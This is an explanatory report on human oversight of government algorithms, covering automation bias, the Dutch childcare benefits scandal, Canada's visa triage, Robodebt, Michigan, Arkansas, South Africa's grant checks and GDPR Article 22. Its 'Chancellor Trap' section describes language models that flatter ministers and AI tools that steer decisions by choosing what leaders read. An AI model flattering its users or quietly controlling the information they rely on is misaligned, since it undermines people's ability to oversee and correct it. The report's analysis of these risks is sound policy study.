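Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that the evidence does not support this.

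An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. Giving officials discretion to override the system is a more serious safeguard, but they often use it badly. Judges, for example, have overridden recommendations for release and detained people, and have treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Meaningful review is said to require officials to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, but explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

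Green's second objection is that oversight policies make poor systems acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". Sele and Chugunova's experiment suggests that such reassurance works. Participants chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time when they had to accept the result and 73% when they could adjust it, although their adjustments made the results worse.

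Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, and upheld a man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But the court can't defend the use of scores in general by saying they make no difference, because there is no reason to show them to judges unless they sometimes change a sentence.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval. The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks too strong. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result as an exception, and workers in the Colorado trial have since used a score well too. The demand for evidence is still justified, because an agency cannot know whether its staff will behave like the Allegheny workers or the Zurich participants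 until it tests them with the caseload they will actually have.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a model to identify suspected childcare benefits fraud. Amnesty International later criticised the model for its "discriminatory loop". *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (Yeung, 2022) describes it as a black box, meaning that people could see its inputs and outputs but not how it reached its results. An official who wanted to check a flag would therefore have had no reasoning to examine. According to Niu, case officers could in theory review individual files, but a high-risk label created a presumption of guilt that was practically impossible to overcome.

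The authority also treated small mistakes as fraud. A parent who made a minor administrative error in good faith, or who paid late, could have to repay all the benefit received so far. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, most of them on low incomes and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. Yeung reports that several victims took their own lives and that the authorities placed more than a thousand children in foster care.

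Better review of the flags would have prevented only part of this harm. Suppose a family had received €8,000 and had not paid €200 of its own share of the childcare costs. A careful official would have found a real discrepancy and confirmed the flag, and the family would have owed the whole €8,000. To protect the family, the official would have needed the power to question the penalty as well as the flag. Amsterdam's Smart Check was much milder, since a flag led only to an investigation.

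### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort applications for temporary resident visas by complexity before officers deal with them. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, analysed the government's own impact assessment of the program and a peer review by the National Research Council. The program automatically finds some applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse an application. Officers also check whether the applicants it finds eligible should be excluded on other grounds, such as security, and can reconsider eligibility if they find a reason to doubt it.

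Officers do not know the rules that the program uses to sort applications, and they receive no information about its analysis. The assessment presents this as a way of protecting their independence, with some reason, since officers cannot defer to a risk label they never see. But not knowing the rules also keeps them from noticing when one is wrong. And if the program clears the easiest cases, officers may come to assume that every remaining application has a problem.

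The sorting can affect who gets a visa even if officers are perfectly fair. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally deserving, but the program clears 60% of one group and 20% of the other for reasons that have nothing to do with merit. Officers review the rest and refuse 30% of those from each group. The overall refusal rate is then 12% for the first group and 24% for the second, although the program has refused nobody and every officer has treated both groups alike. An audit of the officers' decisions would find no bias. To detect the problem, the department would have to compare final outcomes for all applicants, and should preferably also send a random sample of the automatically cleared applications to officers.

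The figures are invented, and Das and colleagues found no evidence of such a gap. But outsiders would have trouble finding one, because the assessment gives little detail about which facts the program uses or how sorting affects the outcome, and many of the bias-testing documents are not public. The peer review praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency, but this does little for applicants, who cannot see the model. Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit trying to work out the criteria from one another's refusals. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for lack of money, although the friend had reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover.

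Human review also depends on what officers read, as the case of Chinook, the tool missing from Canada's AI register, shows. The department has used it since 2018 to condense complex files. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and issued generic refusals that seemed unconnected to the applicant's evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, an officer could still refuse somebody because the summary left out a crucial letter.

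### The Chancellor Trap

Ministers have even less time than visa officers to read original documents, so they depend on others to select, summarise and draft. Niu argues that AI systems that take over this work can gain power without formally deciding anything. The leader keeps the right to decide, but the practical ability to govern moves to whatever controls the flow of information. Niu calls this the Chancellor Trap, after the chancellors who served China's emperors.

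The argument draws on three episodes. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had contradicted him, which taught the others not to correct him. Under the Tang, emperors relied on palace eunuchs to pass on urgent military papers, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor read first. In 1380, a Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. But no emperor could handle so many papers alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one, which emperors usually approved.

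Niu sees a modern counterpart to each. Language models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with the user, so a minister who asks why a policy will work may not learn why it might fail. Search tools show the reader only the documents they rank as most relevant. A fluent draft takes much longer to check or replace than to approve.

The comparison with Zhao Gao is the weakest of the three, because he silenced people deliberately, whereas a model that flatters a minister cannot prosecute an adviser who disagrees. The other two are more convincing because they don't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a housing minister's office receives 400 reports a week, and a program selects ten for the minister to read. The minister might reject the program's advice on half of them and seem independent. But if a report about dangerous boilers ranked eleventh, the minister would not act on it. Comparing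 78% with 22% would miss this influence, because those figures cover only matters that reach the decision-maker. To detect it, the office would need somebody to read a random sample of the other 390 reports.

Human private secretaries also select material and draft documents, so using a program does not necessarily leave a minister worse informed. If the office records what the program leaves out, the program's choices may even be easier to check than a secretary's. However, the secretary's influence would pass to whoever configures the program, who might be a supplier the minister has never met.

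Niu also offers a statistical test covering ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to list any AI incident there in the following year. Niu suggests that capable administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but concedes that the same pattern would appear if they simply had fewer failures. The test has only 80 observations, and its main result is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second version reaches that threshold but relies on six countries. More fundamentally, the quality of online services does not indicate whether a country's leaders use AI to select or draft what they read. The test therefore provides almost no evidence for the mechanism. The case for it rests on the historical comparison and on research on defaults and automation bias.

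Niu suggests at one point that the trap may be inherent in managing complex systems. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject that kind of fatalism. They argue that when responsibility disappears into an AI system, the cause is how people designed the system and the institution around it. Their proposals include clear lines of human accountability and a requirement that staff be able to verify that the system works correctly. Niu proposes similar measures, including records of what a system retrieved and deliberate pauses before approval.

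The danger probably depends largely on whether leaders have other sources of information. An emperor in his palace had few, but an elected housing minister also hears from tenants, journalists and the opposition, any of whom might mention the boilers. It should be greatest where such people cannot speak freely, or where they all rely on the same systems as the minister. The United Arab Emirates, whose Cabinet has adopted 32 AI advisors, could test this argument by withholding the advisors' assessments from ministers for a random selection of proposals and comparing those decisions with the rest.

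## Decisions made with no official involved

Some public bodies let computers decide cases without review by an official. The computers read the records, apply the rules, calculate an amount and send the letter, and a person looks at the case only if somebody objects. Several of these systems have run for decades with little trouble, but others have accused hundreds of thousands of innocent people on the basis of faulty calculations that would have been easy to check.

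### How discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) traces how this way of working developed in stages in the Netherlands, through the example of the office that awards student grants. Its officials once had enormous freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis call such an office a street-level bureaucracy, a term from Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that officials who deal with the public in effect make policy through their daily decisions.

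The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A computer can print a standard letter only if the office has a fixed list of possible decisions, and officials can choose from that list only if they collect the same facts about everyone. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A law of 1986 set out the assessment in such detail that clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials, and only students who formally objected had their cases seen by someone who could judge them. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, other agencies supplied the rest, and the clerks began to disappear as well.

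| | Street-level bureaucracy | Screen-level bureaucracy | System-level bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the process | Decides |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Officials' discretion | Ample | Little | None |

When officials were removed from the process, their discretion passed to system designers and the lawyers who advised them. They had to decide what the law's vague terms meant, which records to use and how to link them. The designers of the student grant system, for example, turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. If the law reduces the cleaner's housing benefit when another adult lives with her, a designer has to define "lives with". Thirty days on the population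 register might seem a sensible definition to a designer who hasn't considered floods.

Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in full automation, partly because a computer is not influenced by seeing who arrived by car. They cite research from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred when the system supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the halfway stage, with an official at a screen, may be the worst of the three stages for the rule of law. One piece of research is limited support for this conclusion, but it fits the evidence on automation bias.

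Full automation makes decisions rigid. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give just a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the system that followed, cameras photographed the number plate and a central agency sent a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed anyone to reduce it for a missing sign. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let people raise facts that the program does not take into account, and panels of citizens to review its results. They also want parliament to examine how designers have translated a law into code, and agencies to publish their decision trees online.

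### Written rules and learned models

Some government software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "refuse if monthly income is above the limit". Other software, often including fraud scoring, uses patterns learned from past cases. Yeung makes this distinction, which matters because much of the alarm about automated government concerns advanced AI, while the failures in Australia, Michigan, Arkansas and South Africa came from fixed formulas. The Dutch childcare benefits case is an exception among the famous scandals because its model learned from past cases.

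A written rule is much easier to challenge than a learned model, because a court can compare the rule with the statute and anybody can test it on a single example. A learned model may contain no such rule, only several hundred weights fitted to past cases. But a written rule's clarity protects people only if somebody challenges it, and a wrong rule produces wrong decisions for everyone whose circumstances it does not fit.

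Some laws are also easier to turn into programmable rules than others. Bovens and Zouridis expect automation to go furthest where a law has an "if this, then that" structure and a large, centralised agency handles many similar cases. A law that requires officials to weigh several interests is harder to program. Nobody can write "the care this person needs" as a simple condition, so an agency that wants to automate such a decision has to replace the judgement with a formula or train a model on people's earlier judgements. Agencies have also been moving towards using data in this way. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe organisations that apply data science to decide where and how to intervene.

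### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt proposal as a way to save money, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

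The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers usually covered a much longer period, often a whole year. If the employer's figure was higher than the total a recipient had declared, something might be wrong. Before the scheme, staff checked such discrepancies by asking the recipient, and if necessary the employer, for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year.

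The scheme removed most of that work. In the online version that began in 2016, a computer sent letters, about 20,000 a week at the peak, asking people to confirm or correct the employer's figure on a website. If they did not reply or could not supply payslips, the system recalculated their benefit by spreading the income evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman has no income for 13 fortnights and claims benefit, then spends the next 13 in a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

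| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned, per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What the system assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings in the fortnights she claimed | A$50 | Not relevant |

The system calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of the first 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

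Averaging gives the right answer for some people. Had she claimed all year and earned A$400 in half of the fortnights and A$600 in the others, the errors would have cancelled out. The method fails when people move on or off benefit during the year, or when their earnings vary so widely that they sometimes lose the benefit. Both are common among people who need welfare. An expert witness to the inquiry pointed out in The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

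The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. It was the government's job to show that a recipient owed it money, but recipients now had to show that they did not, with payslips that might be five years old and come from an employer that had closed. The cleaner with irregular hours would have been a typical target. If she had thrown her payslips away, not having them would have counted against her.

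### The end of Robodebt and the long repair

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful, and stopped relying on averaging alone.

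The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Schneider emphasised in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that people in government had known from the beginning that the scheme conflicted with social security law. Lawyers in the social services department had warned of this in 2014.

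Holmes had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became part of a national scheme. Her preface, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes her surprise at how many other ways the scheme had failed the public and how little interest anyone had taken in whether it was legal. Officials could have found the algorithm's flaw by hand, without a specialist to explain it. Defenders of automation rightly argue that engineers can correct a program's mistake everywhere at once. Engineers could have corrected this one in an afternoon, but the government took more than four years to let them.

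Putting things right has taken longer still. A first settlement in 2020 was worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. People received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Holmes thought a special compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the claimants went back to court in 2024 after further evidence emerged, because they no longer considered the first settlement fair.

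On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment will be around A$3,800. Those who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who asked for individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Much of this is money the government should never have collected or claimed, but the scheme has still cost more than all the unlawful debts it raised.

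### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud. Claimants reported their earnings by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so a person who lost her job halfway through the quarter appeared to be still earning wages while she drew benefits.

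Michigan also accused claimants of dishonesty, which made the mistake more damaging. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The claimant then owed the benefits, a penalty of up to four times their value, and interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, so some people first learned of the finding when the state took part of their pay.

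The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of about 22,000 fully automated findings put the error rate at 93%. Either figure is extremely high. The second row is almost as troubling because it suggests that staff caught many mistakes but still approved thousands of false accusations. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap of 41 percentage points does not measure how much staff reduced errors.

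The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for a breach of their right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. That year the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

### Arkansas's hours of care

Arkansas pays for carers who help older and disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of care to give. The state's human services department then replaced the nurse's decision with a formula. Nurses still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the formula used the answers to place each person in a category with a fixed number of hours, and the nurse could not change the result. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

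Yeung describes a person with an amputated foot whom the system classed as having "no foot problems", so the person seemed to need less help. The entry is hard to fault if taken literally, but a nurse in the same room would have known that the amputation did not reduce the person's need for help. Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet.

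The formula also contained ordinary mistakes. The company that installed it had used a version that did not account properly for diabetes, and an error in coding cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. These errors came to light because people whose hours had fallen sued and their lawyers questioned the experts who had worked on the formula.

There is no overall error rate as clear as Michigan's, partly because nobody had agreed on the correct number of hours for each person. Yeung writes that half of the state's Medicaid recipients were worse off. That cannot be right for Medicaid as a whole, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, most of whom never had a carer. The figure more plausibly describes people in the home-care programme.

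In 2018 a state judge ordered the department to stop using the formula because the department had not properly notified the public and invited comments before adopting it. The ruling did not settle whether a formula may set a person's hours of care, and the state later brought in a different scoring system.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa has automated refusals on a far larger scale. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for unemployed adults during the pandemic, and has extended it ever since. The grant now pays R370 a month, or about US$23, to people with less than R624 a month of their own. People apply online, and a program looks for them in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. A second check uses information from their bank on how much money came in that month.

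Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found both checks badly flawed. Even the government accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stay on them long after they have left a job or a course. The bank check is more up to date but counts every deposit as income. If a neighbour pays R700 into a woman's account so that she can buy his groceries in town, she is over the limit and loses the grant. She could appeal, but the rules barred new evidence, so she could not explain what the money was for.

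The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. Researchers suggested in 2021 that the system was rejecting about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the employment data and how often people change jobs, without checking individual refusals. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that at the 2026 appeal hearing the organisations that brought the case cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed.

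Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect, mostly because fewer people applied. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and about 69% were approved in both months. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital process, but the regulations had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. A settlement later raised it to R624. Those who did not apply perhaps had no smartphone or thought they no longer qualified, and an audit of the program's refusals would have missed them.

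The National Treasury defended the checks as protection against fraud and waste in a very large programme. It argued that bank records were the most reliable way to establish income and that a broader appeal process could correct the mistakes. Twala agreed that a government may use safeguards but concluded that these served to keep spending down, which the Treasury denied. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million people, although it estimated that 18.3 million qualified. Whatever the motive, wrongly refusing people saves money, which gives an office little reason to look for errors.

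On 23 January 2025 Twala declared the database and bank checks, as set out in the regulations, unconstitutional. The order defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. It also allowed people to apply in person and to bring new evidence on appeal, and required the government to plan increases in both the grant and the income limit.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research group, took part as a friend of the court to explain the risks of automated decisions. By 25 November the court had not ruled. *Decision on basic income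 support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that about 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028, and that a decision on a permanent basic income policy was on hold until the judgment.

### Automation that works

Successful systems get much less attention, and few agencies publish error rates for them. Bovens and Zouridis give none for Dutch student grants or speeding fines. They report that most drivers paid at once or after computer-generated reminders and that very few appealed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a driver may pay a small, incorrect fine rather than take the trouble to contest it.

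In 2020 the US tax authority used recent tax returns to work out who should get a pandemic payment, and it sent most people the money without an application. By early June it had made 159 million payments worth US$267 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that nearly 1.1 million payments, worth almost US$1.4 billion, had gone to dead people by the end of April. These were less than 1% of the payments, and no living person lost income because of them. The more serious problem was missed payments to people too poor to file a tax return. The authority later wrote to about nine million people who might have missed a payment they were entitled to.

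Some countries have made this kind of automation routine. Norway's tax authority fills in people's returns with figures from employers and banks, and taxpayers who do nothing are treated as having accepted the result. Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance for most children born there without requiring an application. Automatic payment also reaches people who would have given up on a form.

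The later history of the Dutch student grants office shows that a good record with automation in one task may not extend to another. Its successor agency used a simple risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. People carried out the checks, so the process was not fully automated, but the profile led the agency to check students with a migration background far more often than others. In 2024 the government apologised and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

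### What separates the two groups

The clearest difference lies in how closely the computer's data match the fact that matters in law.

| System | Fact that matters in law | What the computer used | Usual result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speeding fines | How fast the car was going | A camera's measurement | A fixed fine |
| US pandemic payments | Income in a tax year | The tax return for a recent year | A payment too many, or a missing one |
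| Robodebt | Earnings in each fortnight | Earnings over a longer period, spread evenly | A debt of thousands of dollars |
| Michigan | Deliberate misreporting of weekly earnings | Quarterly wages and unanswered questions | Repayment with a heavy penalty |
| Arkansas | The help a person needs | A category based on a questionnaire | Too few hours of care |
| South Africa | Regular income | All deposits in a month | No grant |

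In the last four rows, the computer relied on a proxy, and accurate data can still be a poor proxy. The Australian employers' figures were mostly correct as totals for the period, and South African banks presumably record deposits accurately.

Clear rules help for the same reason, but only if they are the rules in the statute. The rule "divide by the number of fortnights" was clear, but it was not in Australian law.

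Automating decisions in people's favour is safer than automating decisions against them, but small penalties such as speeding fines can also be automated when the measurement is good. A system that hands out benefits can still do harm. The South African program awards grants to millions of people, but when its data are wrong it tends to refuse applicants, who may then have nothing to eat that week.

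People affected by a wrong decision have to be able to get it corrected easily. A Dutch driver could appeal to a prosecutor, who would look at the case. In Michigan the notice might never reach the claimant, in Australia claimants needed payslips from years before, and in South Africa they could not submit new facts. All three governments had a formal way to challenge the decision, but it failed most of the people who needed it.

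Six systems are too few to prove which of these conditions matters most, and the evidence may be skewed because scandals lead to inquiries while mistakes in other systems may go unnoticed. But the conditions suggest a practical compromise in which the program approves claims and sends the rest to an official, much as Canada's visa triage does. Suppose a benefit office receives 100,000 claims a year, and the records clearly support 70,000 of them. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and an official works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing every claim would take about 21 officials, and reviewing the remaining 30,000 would take just over six. The office would save most of the labour, and nobody would lose a benefit before an official had read their file. As in Canada, though, officials might come to suspect every claim the program passed on.

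This compromise would not have worked for Robodebt, whose whole purpose was to find debts, but a test would have. The department could have run the averaging formula on a thousand old cases and compared the results with the debts its staff had calculated from payslips.

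## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

Suppose the benefit office refuses the cleaner's claim because the population register still lists her sister at her address, although the sister has moved out. The second adult raised the cleaner's score to 82, and an official signed the refusal already selected on the screen. Somebody ought to explain this to the cleaner, correct it, and find out how many other claimants have lost their benefit in the same way. But several people and organisations contributed to the refusal, and each can truthfully say that another was also responsible.

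### One refusal and the people behind it

Accountability usually has to start with the cleaner, because only she both knows that her sister has left and has a reason to object. Her letter gives "household income above the limit" as the reason and doesn't mention the register or the score. She may think the office added up her wages wrongly and send in more payslips, which will not help.

The official who signed the refusal can tell the claimant what the screen showed but not why the score was 82. Janssen, Brous and colleagues, in *Data governance* (2020), cite research on automated public services in which officials became mediators rather than decision-makers, and the people affected could not see who held the real authority. Managers may still blame the official for the bad refusal, and they have formal grounds to do so because the official had the power to override the score. But an official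 with 84 seconds for each claim and no access to the calculation had little chance of catching the mistake, and a reprimand would not fix it for the next claimant.

The agency is the strongest candidate to answer for the cleaner being unable to pay her rent, because it chose the program, the threshold and the number of staff. Its managers can reply that another public body runs the register. Janssen and colleagues describe how data suppliers can argue that no data set is ever completely accurate, and may even write this into their agreements, while those who operate the system blame the data for wrong decisions. Both are right, but neither argument settles the cleaner's rent.

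The vendor made other choices before the agency signed a contract. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, an organisation that starts using an AI system rarely makes all the relevant decisions about it. The vendor may have set the weight given to a second adult by studying claims in a different city. If the cleaner's lawyer asks for the weights, the vendor can call them a trade secret, meaning information that is commercially valuable because competitors do not have it. The vendor has a real interest in secrecy, since a rival that could read the model could copy it. But if the agency cannot see the weights either, the state is refusing somebody for reasons it does not know.

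The minister answers to parliament for all of this, at least in principle, but sees only totals. The minister can assure parliament that officials take every decision, which is formally true because officials sign each one. The threshold that decided the cleaner's case is a setting in a program, so members of parliament may never have had occasion to question it.

| Where accountability breaks | What can repair it | What the repair leaves undone |
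|---|---|---|
| The cleaner does not know that a program was involved | Notice with the decision | She still cannot tell what went wrong |
| She does not know which fact counted against her | Reasons specific to her case | Other people with the same error may not notice it |
| The official cannot realistically change the result | Appeal to somebody with time, authority and access to new evidence | It helps only people who appeal |
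| The vendor keeps its method secret | Contract terms that open the model to auditors, or inspection by a court | The cleaner has to trust whoever inspects it |
| Nobody looks for a pattern across cases | An audit of randomly chosen decisions | Somebody must have the power to act on the findings |
| Parliament and the press do not know the system exists | A public register | It does not reopen anybody's claim |

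These repairs depend on one another. Suppose out-of-date register entries lead to 2,000 wrong refusals, and a tenth of those people appeal and win. Every appeal would have been decided correctly, but 1,800 people would still be without their benefit. To find them, the agency would have to treat the 200 successful appeals as evidence that other refusals may also be wrong. Janssen and colleagues therefore want agencies to design accountability for the whole system, including how data enter it, how staff use the results and who checks the outcomes.

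Some harm occurs without a decision. In their study of Canada's visa triage, Das and colleagues found that the official impact assessment did not adequately capture how waiting and delay affect applicants. An applicant whose file a program has put at the bottom of a queue has no refusal to appeal, and most of the law described below applies only once a decision has been made.

### Article 22 and the official who signs

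The best-known legal rule separating assisted from automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which binds both public bodies and companies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a housing benefit clearly does.

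The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, put her side of the case and contest the result. Benefit offices normally rely on a law, and for them Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. How well the GDPR protects the cleaner therefore depends heavily on the law her own parliament wrote.

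The difficult word in Article 22 is "solely". Read literally, the article does not cover the office whose officials have 84 seconds for each recommended refusal and sign nearly all of them, because a person took part in every refusal. European data protection authorities have long rejected this reading. Their guidelines require more than token oversight, by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidelines do not bind courts, and an office that disagrees can wait for somebody to sue.

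In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made a token human signature much less useful for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld how it weighted each factor as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it did not have the information to do so.

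This reasoning fits the cleaner's refusal well. If officials nearly always follow the score, the decision was arguably made when the program produced the 82, before anyone signed it. Courts may not extend the ruling this far, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the gap that worried the court is smaller when a single public body both calculates the score and acts on it.

The court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Wisconsin judge who departed from the bail recommendation in roughly a quarter of cases would be much harder to classify. Agreement rates alone do not show whether officials deferred to the system, so a claimant would need evidence that only the office can produce, such as how long officials had each file open.

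### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered explanations for automated decisions and trade secrecy in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court had to interpret that phrase.

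The court ruled that the company must explain, in a way the person can understand, which of her data it used and how it used them to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step of the calculation. The court suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough.

For the cleaner, such an explanation could be one sentence: "With one adult at your address, your score would have been 41, and we would have paid your claim." She would see that the problem was her sister, not her wages, and would know what evidence to send. The vendor could still keep its several hundred weights secret, so in a single case secrecy and accountability conflict less than vendors sometimes suggest.

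If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the court requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests. National law cannot settle the matter in advance with a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. This is sensible for individual complaints, but it does little to show whether a model treats everybody with irregular hours unfairly. To find that out, somebody has to examine the whole model, or at least a large sample of its results.

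The right to this explanation has the same weakness as Article 22. It applies only to automated decisions, so an office that can show that its officials really decide does not have to give one. The cleaner would then have to rely on the ordinary duty of public bodies to give reasons, which varies by country and may produce only "household income above the limit".

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

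In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to change Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that organisations may take such decisions if one of the three conditions is met. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision.

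The change from prohibition to permission could affect close cases even though the three conditions would have stayed, because courts generally read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were reluctant to agree. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. In April the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the next draft preserved the prohibition "with limited exemptions". That draft kept a milder version of the Commission's idea about contracts in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law. An organisation would not have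 to show that automation was the only way to take the decision.

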